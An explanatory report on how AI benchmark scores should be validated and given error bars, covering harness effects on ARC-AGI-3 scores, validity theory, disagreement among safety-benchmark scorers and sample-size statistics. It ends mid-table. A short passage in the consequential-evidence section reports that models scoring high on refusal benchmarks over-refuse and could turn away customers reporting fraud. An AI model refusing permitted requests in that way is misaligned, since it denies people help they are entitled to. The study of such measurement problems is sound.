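# Evidence standards and certification tiers for AI evaluation instruments

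## What an AI evaluation instrument is and who relies on its scores

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and to track progress from one model to the next. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability.

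That definition covers the questions and the marking. It leaves out the wording of the prompt, the software around the model, how long the model may think, and what gets published afterwards. These choices also affect the score, sometimes by more than the gap between two models. An evaluation instrument therefore consists of the items (single tasks or questions), the test setup (the prompts, tools, software and limits under which a model takes the test), the scorer (whatever decides if a response counts as right), the aggregation rule that turns many results into one figure, and the reporting rule. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation down in much the same way, and adds the exact identity of the system under test, including its version and settings. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice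 from the US standards agency NIST on its draft guidance of January 2026, calls such evaluations "a common measurement instrument".

### One score taken apart

In September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, tested it on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores on the same 55 items, 62.7% and 99.9%.

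The items are small turn-based video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The benchmark has 135 games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it. The foundation publishes 25 of them, reserves 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and keeps the last 55 private for a competition. Astra played the semi-private games. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it, and otherwise sent it back to its designer. Its statement that humans can solve every game therefore follows from how it chose the games.

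In a short prompt, the foundation tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model gets no extra tools, and the foundation stops it on any level once it has used five times as many actions as the median human. A harness is the software that passes messages between the model and the game and controls what the model can remember. The foundation used two harnesses for Astra. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

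The scorer is a program that counts actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the level score is the square of *h/a*, capped at 115%. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. According to ARC Prize's documentation, *h* is the action count of the upper-median player among the people who completed the level, meaning third place out of four or out of five. On hard levels, the baseline can depend on very few people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the plays for each public game, and in one of them, bp35, only two of fourteen players reached the end. The baseline for its last level would be the action count of the slower of those two.

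The aggregation rule weights each level by its number, so that the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. For a game with *n* levels of which the model completes the first *k*, with level scores *S*, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The total is the plain average over all games.

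Finally, ARC Prize's reporting rule, set out in its policy *ARC Prize Verified*, is to use a single run for each result and label the harness. The policy also caps a run at $10,000, although every Astra run in the published table cost more, from about $17,000 to almost $50,000. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* add that tasks a model could not finish count as incorrect.

### Changing a part gives a different instrument

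The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. With the games and the scoring rule held constant, the results on the semi-private set were these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
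| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort makes a difference of 45 points under the harness in the left-hand column but hardly matters under the one in the right-hand column. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the model barely needs to think about these games, which is roughly the opposite of what they would conclude from the left-hand column alone.

OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. With the reasoning retained and the history condensed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells the interface that offers those settings, so it has a stake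 in the finding, but the foundation's own runs of Astra also support it.

The foundation had reason to use a plain harness, because a score from a custom one partly measures the ingenuity of whoever wrote it. In early tests, outside researchers built harnesses around a few public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The objection is a good one against hand-built strategies but much weaker against general memory settings that contain nothing specific to the games. The foundation said in its April paper that official scores would use no harness, but it now reports both conditions side by side.

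Scores also depend on which games are used. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which determine its official score. Changes to the scorer have had less effect so far. In April 2026 the foundation moved the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the ceiling for a level from 100% to 115%, which lifted scores by about half a point. Changing the exponent would affect scores far more. Without the squaring, a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline would earn 50% instead of 25%. The weighting of levels also affects the result. A model that matches the human baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the fifth gets 66.7%, but would get 80% if the levels were weighted equally.

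Poor reporting of scores can undo careful work on the rest of an evaluation. The foundation published both of Astra's scores on launch day, yet The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9%. The foundation makes no such claim for the score. But ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without naming the harness, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% appear in one column as if they came from the same instrument.

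Other benchmarks have similar trouble. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, had to correct the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (a system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model). The card had described a change in how the company graded a test named BenchCAD, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include that change. It can also be uncertain which model was tested, because a score may reflect a mixture of two models and a filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that safety filters refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

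### Who relies on the scores

Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and under what safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests the company ran before release under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. The company based its risk assessment partly on finding Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). If the instruments behind that comparison were inaccurate, the error would carry over into the risk assessment. Evaluations can also lead a developer to raise its risk rating. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changes its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity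 evaluations.

Auditors and other outside evaluators check such findings. The same card cites external testing by METR, a research organisation, as consistent with the company's assessment. The qualifications for this work are still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the subject.

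The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of regulators relying on these scores. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks influence which general-purpose models the act classes as carrying systemic risk. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a method for this classification. It would statistically condense scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks into a few underlying dimensions and use the result to identify models with "high-impact capabilities". The proposal has no legal force, but the stakes have grown because the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

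Buyers have the most everyday use for scores. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, announced an agreement with NIST's AI centre, CAISI. The centre will help GSA select and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. The two will also work on tools for measuring performance after an agency has adopted a system (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026).

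These users need different things from a score. An agency choosing between vendors has reason to prefer the Standard harness, which treats every model alike. A company already committed to OpenAI's interface learns more from the Provider Adapter figure. A regulator concerned with a model's maximum capability would be badly served by any setup that wipes the model's memory between moves. An instrument's context of use is the decision, population and conditions for which someone has found it fit. Astra's 62.7% may be adequate evidence in one context and misleading in another.

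### Validity, reliability and calibration

A bathroom scale can illustrate the three basic terms. If its owner steps on it five times in a row and every reading is within 0.1 kg of 72.0 kg, the scale has high reliability. This means the reading changes little when the owner repeats the measurement under conditions that differ only in ways that should not matter.

The scale may still be wrong. The owner calibrates it by putting known weights of 20, 40 and 60 kg on it, and finds that it reads 2 kg too heavy each time, to within 0.2 kg. Calibration establishes how readings relate to known reference points, with a stated uncertainty, so the owner can now convert a reading of 72 kg to a weight of about 70 kg.

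Suppose the owner now takes the corrected weight as a measure of physical fitness. The scale works, but a muscular person and an unfit one can weigh the same, so weight alone does not show how fit someone is. This is a failure of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. Validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same reading can be valid for setting a drug dose by body weight and invalid for judging fitness.

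The textbook chapter *Validity*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the equivalent for AI. In its hypothetical example, a coding benchmark has very stable rankings, but its items came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that had that site in their training data. The scores would be repeatable but would not support the claim that these models can code. More items and tighter error bars would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of something other than coding ability.

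Astra's scores raise both kinds of question. In the Standard harness, the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. A little reasoning may hurt performance, or one of the two runs may have been unlucky, but nobody can tell from one run per setting. The scores are also easy to misinterpret, because 100% is not the level of an ordinary person. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it, while the average tester also loses points on unfinished levels.

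### Four meanings of "calibrated"

Benchmark builders like the word "calibrated", and it has at least four meanings.

The oldest sense of "calibration" belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines calibration as an operation in two steps. The first step relates reference values, with their uncertainties, to the instrument's readings. The second uses that relation to get a result from a new reading. The bathroom scale went through both steps. Turning its dial back by 2 kg would be an adjustment, not a calibration.

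In psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, calibration means placing test items on a common scale of difficulty. An item response model uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each item's difficulty and each test taker's ability. Two people, or two AI models, can then take different sets of items and still receive comparable scores.

The third meaning concerns the scorer, which is often itself a language model, known as an LLM judge. Its builders may call it calibrated once they have compared its verdicts with human labels on the same responses. The human labels serve as the known weights, but human raters disagree among themselves.

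Finally, a model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This is a property of the model, not the instrument, and it is no evidence that the instrument is accurate. A benchmark can measure this kind of calibration while being uncalibrated itself in all the other ways.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes its games as "difficulty-calibrated" through testing with people. That testing screened out games that were too hard and provided a human reference point for each level, which is more than many benchmarks have. A metrologist would still want to know the uncertainty of a baseline that may come from two players, and a psychometrician would want an estimated difficulty for every game. Whether either gap matters depends on who uses the score. A researcher looking for a rough sign of progress can accept both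 gaps, but a regulator setting a legal threshold probably cannot. What evidence does an instrument need for each use before others rely on its scores?

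## Validity evidence for the claim a score supports

The evidence an instrument needs depends on what its users want to conclude from the score. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer more questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised science questions in general, and weaker still that it has a general ability to reason. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) assesses these claims separately, although all are based on the same scores.

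### Validity belongs to a claim

Writing about psychological tests in 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl said that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences". For example, an entrance exam can predict college grades well and still be a poor measure of intelligence. Samuel Messick later extended validity to include the consequences of acting on scores. The field's main professional guide, the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, also ties validity to interpretations and uses of scores, as Shepard (2016) notes in *Evaluating test validity*. Each use of a score therefore needs its own evidence.

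Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure called the argument-based approach. Anyone who wants to use a score lists every inference between the test taker's answers and the final decision, then looks for evidence on each, focusing mostly on the doubtful ones.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues disagreed in 2004, arguing that validity is a property of the test itself. In their view, a test is valid if differences in the construct (the property it is meant to measure) cause differences in the scores, however the scores are used. This definition is simple but hard to apply to "reasoning" in a language model, because nobody has identified a single property that would cause those differences. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favors Cronbach and Meehl's older view, in which a construct gets its meaning from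 a web of expected relations with other constructs and with observable results. The main difficulty in applying this view to reasoning is establishing those relations.

In AI, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates the loose everyday idea of a concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, researchers first choose the groups and list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, then decide who or what will count those patterns. People with no technical training can help debate an explicit definition, which would be hard if it existed only in scoring code. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) adds a template for writing such definitions and a worksheet for checking them.

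Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim a score is meant to support, which suits people who have to use a benchmark someone else designed. If the claim concerns exactly what the instrument measures, the main questions are whether the items cover it and whether the result holds in other settings. A claim about some other observable outcome needs evidence that the scores predict that outcome. A claim about something abstract, like reasoning, needs evidence about the construct itself. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) condenses this into three questions for policymakers: what does someone claim, what did they test, and do the two match?

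### From a score to a decision

Suppose a developer gives its model 300 requests for help with fraud, and an LLM judge marks 12 of the answers, or 4%, as unsafe. A bank wants to conclude that it can use the model in a customer chatbot without an extra filter. The table lists the inferences that lead from the 4% score to that conclusion, with most of the step names taken from Kane.

| Step | Inference | Evidence it needs | Result that would break it |
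|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The 12 marked answers are the unsafe ones | Experts read a sample of marked and unmarked answers | They find usable fraud advice among the unmarked ones |
| Generalisation | About 4% of answers to all such requests would be unsafe | A sampling rule, fresh requests, repeated runs | Rewording the requests raises the rate to 15% |
| Explanation | The low rate reflects unwillingness to help with fraud | Agreement with other fraud tests, and separate tests of knowledge and of over-caution | The model knows too little to help, or refuses anything about money |
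| Extrapolation | The bank's customers would seldom get such help | A supervised trial and deliberate attacks on the chatbot | People who persist for several turns get help far more often |
| Decision | The bank can do without a filter | Estimates of the harm from missed cases and the cost of a filter | The remaining harm would cost more than the filter |

Strong evidence in one row cannot make up for missing evidence in another. For example, the developer could test 30,000 requests and still learn nothing about customers who persist.

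Few benchmark papers come close to setting out such a chain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. The selection started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening with a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and the authors' claims.

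Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concern something contested, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the papers use complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, all the items come from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some do. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 53.4% give some evidence that the benchmark measures the right thing, a generous count because it includes papers that merely suggest their design captures users' intentions better.

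These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024. Still, only very large errors would change the overall picture.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on school maths, but ask for more clarity when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning".

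### Content evidence

Content evidence shows whether the items cover what the claim covers. To collect it, researchers list the parts of the construct, have experts assign each item to a part, and compare the actual coverage with the intended coverage. Parts with no items and items that test something else both count against the instrument.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares what benchmark questions test with a regulatory standard, the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) that matter for systemic risk. The researchers took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU and the bias test BBQ, and had a language model tag each question with all the listed capabilities and propensities it tests. They had first compared the model's tags with those of human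 experts on 597 questions. Agreement beyond chance was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions bear on the tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% on unreliable performance. A question can fall under more than one heading. Only 11,696 tags were for capabilities, and 9,502 of those were for handling several media, mostly on text questions that merely describe something visual. The researchers found 31 questions on offensive cyber skills, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 5 on autonomy, but none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

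High marks on these six benchmarks are therefore almost no evidence about the risks that worry regulators most. The study does not establish that these risks go untested, because its corpus leaves out SecureBio, a biological-risk test that Prandi and colleagues list among those OpenAI and Anthropic report. The tagging is also loose. It counts 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination because it treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. The corpus also seems to include MMLU's practice material, since it contains 115,700 MMLU questions and the actual test has about 14,000.

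### Criterion evidence

Criterion evidence compares scores with a result that people care about and can observe directly. In a predictive study, researchers score a set of models, deploy them, and later check whether the higher-scoring models performed better in use. In a concurrent study, they compare the scores with an established measure taken at the same time. If the scores and the results hardly correlate, the instrument is unfit for forecasting those results, although it may measure something else. The models need to differ widely in ability. If every model scores between 94% and 97%, a study may find no relationship even where one exists.

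Evidence that a score predicts another outcome can justify using the score even if nobody fully understands it. If olympiad maths scores reliably predicted accuracy on textbook linear algebra, a user could rely on them for that purpose without deciding whether they measure reasoning.

AI benchmarks have the least validity evidence for real-world prediction. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of papers compare their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is a less demanding test than tracking how models perform in actual use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research by Meimandi and colleagues that found evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them. The American plan to test models in federal workflows could produce better data if the agencies publish how well benchmark scores predicted the outcomes.

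### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Two tests of the same construct should rank models similarly (convergent evidence), and more similarly than tests of different constructs do (discriminant evidence). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described how to check both at once by measuring several traits with several methods and correlating all the results. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, benchmarks A and B each test the same models on fraud and privacy. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

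| | A: fraud | A: privacy | B: fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: privacy** | 0.50 | | |
| **B: fraud** | 0.85 | 0.35 | |
| **B: privacy** | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Scores on the two fraud tests correlate at 0.85, which is higher than the correlation between fraud and privacy scores within A (0.50) or within B (0.70), so the fraud scores appear to reflect something about fraud. Scores on the two privacy tests correlate at only 0.30. A model's privacy rank on B is easier to predict from its fraud rank on B than from its privacy rank on A, which suggests that the privacy scores mostly reflect how each benchmark works.

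Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this logic to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and dropped eight of the benchmarks because of saturated scores or formatting problems. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. Among capability benchmarks, correlations between knowledge tests and reasoning tests were about as strong as correlations within each group, so a model's separate scores for the two may not reflect separate abilities. A shared score format, such as multiple choice or an LLM judge, predicted agreement between benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a joint regression).

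The same data can cast doubt on what a single benchmark measures. Accuracy on BBQ, which developers report as a measure of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

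Weak correlations do not prove that a benchmark is bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. Desai and colleagues chose which benchmarks to group under each concept, and they did not control for general ability, which probably raises the correlations between capability tests.

Consistency within a single instrument cannot replace these comparisons, because ratings can agree with one another while measuring the wrong thing. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, examined an instrument in which a language model rates other models on nine dimensions, with six ratings for each. In an early version, the six ratings for tool use had a consistency of 0.758, above the usual threshold of 0.70. But scores collapsed whenever models had no access to tools, because the instrument penalised them for not using any.

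### Swapping prompts and scorers

Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks as released, so they could not fully separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated these effects using five benchmarks of harmful requests: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, here an LLM judge with its instructions, rubric and scale. The researchers paired every prompt set with every scorer, giving 25 combinations.

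The study tested 13 open models. Four were standard chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three were models whose developers had removed the tendency to refuse, and six were popular fine-tuned versions, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers. Differences between scorers on a given prompt set therefore come from the scoring alone.

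On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97.4% of answers as unsafe because it counts almost anything that resembles an answer. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons between models because its results barely differ from one model to another.

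To compare how scorers and prompts affect unsafe rates, the researchers swapped the scorers while holding the prompts fixed, then swapped the prompts while holding the scorer fixed. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rates was 15.5 percentage points when swapping scorers and 9.9 when swapping prompts. Scorers mattered more for 8 of the 13 models (one-sided p = 0.05), and the researchers call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive. The size of the disagreement between scorers also depended on how builders chose the prompts. Scorers differed most on HarmEval's prompts, which its builders had filtered for toxic wording, and less on prompts chosen to have a specific, checkable answer.

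The choice of benchmark also changed which models looked safe. Models were ranked from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest). Gemma 2 stayed between 11 and 13 in every combination, and two of the models without refusals stayed between 1 and 4. In the middle, one finance model ranged over nine positions, and another finance model and a medical one ranged over six each. Any of these benchmarks would probably identify a model that refuses nothing, but a buyer choosing between two middling models could get different answers from different benchmarks.

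For the Campbell-Fiske comparison, the researchers treated harm categories as the traits and benchmarks as the methods.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
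| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The convergent correlation is higher in four of the ten categories, but only by 0.003 to 0.029. Such margins mean very little with 13 models. A single rank correlation of 0.84 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95, and averaging over pairs of benchmarks reduces that uncertainty only to a limited extent because the models stay the same. The gaps in the last three rows are much larger and deserve more weight. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as a question about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers count a general explanation as unsafe, while others count only step-by-step help.

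Even the good result for fraud would not help the bank much, because its decision depends on the unsafe rate. Rankings don't reflect how strict a scorer is, so two benchmarks could put the models in the same order and still report unsafe rates of 4% and 30%.

The study has other limits. The models are small and open, so large commercial models may behave differently. Several of the tested models are variants of the same base model, so there are fewer than 13 independent cases. The researchers matched harm categories by label, which can hide differences in the prompts. They also swapped each scorer as a whole, so the results do not show whether the judge model, the rubric or the threshold causes the variation.

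### Consequential evidence

Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people act on the scores. Researchers can collect it by tracking which models buyers chose, what developers changed to raise their scores, and who was harmed by mistakes. The evidence counts against a use of the instrument if scores rise while the underlying property stays the same, or if decisions based on the scores harm people the instrument's builders overlooked.

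A model can get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark by refusing everything. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tend to do worse on tests for over-refusal, or excessive caution. A bank that chose its chatbot by refusal score alone might get one that turns away customers who want to report a fraud. Borsboom would call this a bad decision, not a problem with the test's validity, but either way the bank needs evidence about whether the score is a good basis for choosing a chatbot.

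### When the evidence is enough

Validity research has no natural end. Salaudeen and colleagues note that people are still trying to improve the validity of intelligence tests after more than a century of use, and that no checklist can settle the question of validity for AI. Wallach and colleagues add that users must examine validity again in every new context. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews recommendations from 52 studies, describes evaluation results as provisional. No instrument could therefore meet an entry requirement that its validity be settled.

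That conclusion is right about a certificate that calls a benchmark valid without saying for what, but it is much less convincing for a narrow claim. To support the claim that a model gets 85% of GPQA's questions right in a given test setup, an evaluator needs a correct answer key, a sound record of the run and some estimate of the error. The evaluator doesn't have to settle what reasoning is first, and further research on that question wouldn't cast doubt on the claim.

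Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers set the acceptable level of risk in advance and require more evidence where mistakes would do more harm. A claim about reasoning in medical triage would need independent replication, while one about puzzle games could be accepted with less evidence. The decision-makers then publish one of three verdicts: the evidence is sufficient, specific gaps remain and another review is scheduled, or the evidence is inadequate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades safety studies on a similar scale, and even its top grade permits only "moderate confidence". Under such a rule, the bank could accept that one model is safer than another on fraud requests and still reject the claim that the safer model needs no filter.

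This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to judge when the evidence is sufficient. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own grades subjective, and the reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study reached only moderate agreement on much simpler questions. A validity requirement would therefore need written criteria and at least two assessors who grade the evidence independently.

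## Reliability evidence and error bars

Even a score that supports a well-chosen claim can change when someone repeats the test, and reliability evidence shows by how much. In the bank's example, 12 of a model's 300 answers to fraud requests (4%) were unsafe. That rate might have been different if the developer had written 300 other requests, run the same ones again, reworded the instructions or put the model in different software.

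The usual way to express such uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, but an ordinary interval covers only part of it.

| Source of variation | Example | Does an ordinary interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 300 other fraud requests | Yes, if the items resemble a random, independent sample |
| Repeated runs | The model answers the same request differently the second time | Yes, mixed in with the item variation |
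| Prompt wording | "Answer briefly" instead of "Explain your answer" | No |
| Test setup | Different tools, memory or time limits | No |

An evaluator computes a confidence interval from the spread of results within one test. If every item used the same prompt and software, the interval doesn't reflect how results would vary with other prompts or software. It also leaves out disagreement between scorers.

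The missing parts can be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites research in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by 13% to 75%. The *Conclusion* of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook states that prompt sensitivity is often larger than the differences between the models that a benchmark is supposed to separate.

### The standard error of a score

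Suppose a model gets a randomly chosen item right with probability *p*. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean result is *p*, and because 1 and 0 are their own squares, the variance is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent results add up, so the sum over *n* items has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the sum by *n* to get the score divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

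$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many items. The bank's 4% on 300 requests has a margin of about 2.2 points, so the rate for similar requests could plausibly be from 2% to 6%.

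The formula is unreliable when the observed failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gives no unsafe answers, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test had ruled out any failure. A better rule is that after *n* independent items without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). A model that gives no unsafe answers to 300 independent requests could therefore still have a true failure rate of 1%.

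### Related items count for less

Benchmarks often contain several questions about one passage, or several versions of one template. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get more than one question about it wrong, so the results are not independent.

Suppose the 500 items form 100 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of a group's total now includes the covariance between every pair of items in it. For groups of *m* items with correlation *ρ*, this multiplies the variance of the score by

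$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$$

The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 2.2, from 3.5 points to about 5.2. In effect, the benchmark has 227 independent items instead of 500. An evaluator can correct for this without knowing the correlation by computing the standard error from the spread of the 100 group averages.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 77% on the same 500 items. Someone who treats these as two unrelated samples adds their variances and gets a margin of 5.1 points on the difference, far too wide to tell the models apart. But hard items tend to be hard for both models. A paired comparison subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item, which removes much of that shared difficulty. If *b* is the share of items that only A gets right and *c* the share that only B gets right, then

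$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* at 6% and *c* at 3%, A leads by 3 points with a margin of error of 2.6, so the lead is probably real. Both calculations use the same data, but the paired one requires each model's result on every item.

The same formula gives the number of items, *n*, that a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, *n* must be about 7.85 × (*b* + *c* − *d*²)/*d*². The table assumes that the better model scores 80% and that exactly one of the two models is right on 9% of the items.

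| True difference | Items needed, paired | Items needed per model, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 275 | 1,090 |
| 3 points | 780 | 2,940 |
| 1 point | 7,060 | 25,600 |

A one-point lead on a benchmark with a few hundred items is very weak evidence that one model is better. Detecting a difference that small takes more items, and usually more still when the items come in related groups.

Gringras's data show how much pairing matters. Models answered safety questions directly and then inside ReAct, a program that has a model alternate between reasoning and acting. The share of safe answers was 0.8 percentage points lower with ReAct. An interval that treats the two sets of answers as independent runs from −1.7 to +0.2 and so includes zero, while one that keeps the answers to each question together runs from −1.2 to −0.2. The drop is probably real but small, and Gringras had decided in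 advance that differences under 2 points would not matter for deployment.

### These items or all such items

An accuracy figure can describe performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark or on all potential items similar to them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

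The two need different error bars. Let *B* be the variance between items in the model's chance of success, and *W* the average variance between runs on the same item. Together they make up the *p*(1 − *p*) of the ordinary formula. If the evaluator runs each of *n* items *K* times, then

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}} \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

The choice of items adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, because benchmark accuracy covers only those items. In the 500-item example with independent items, suppose *B* is 0.12 and *W* is 0.04.

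| Runs per item | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
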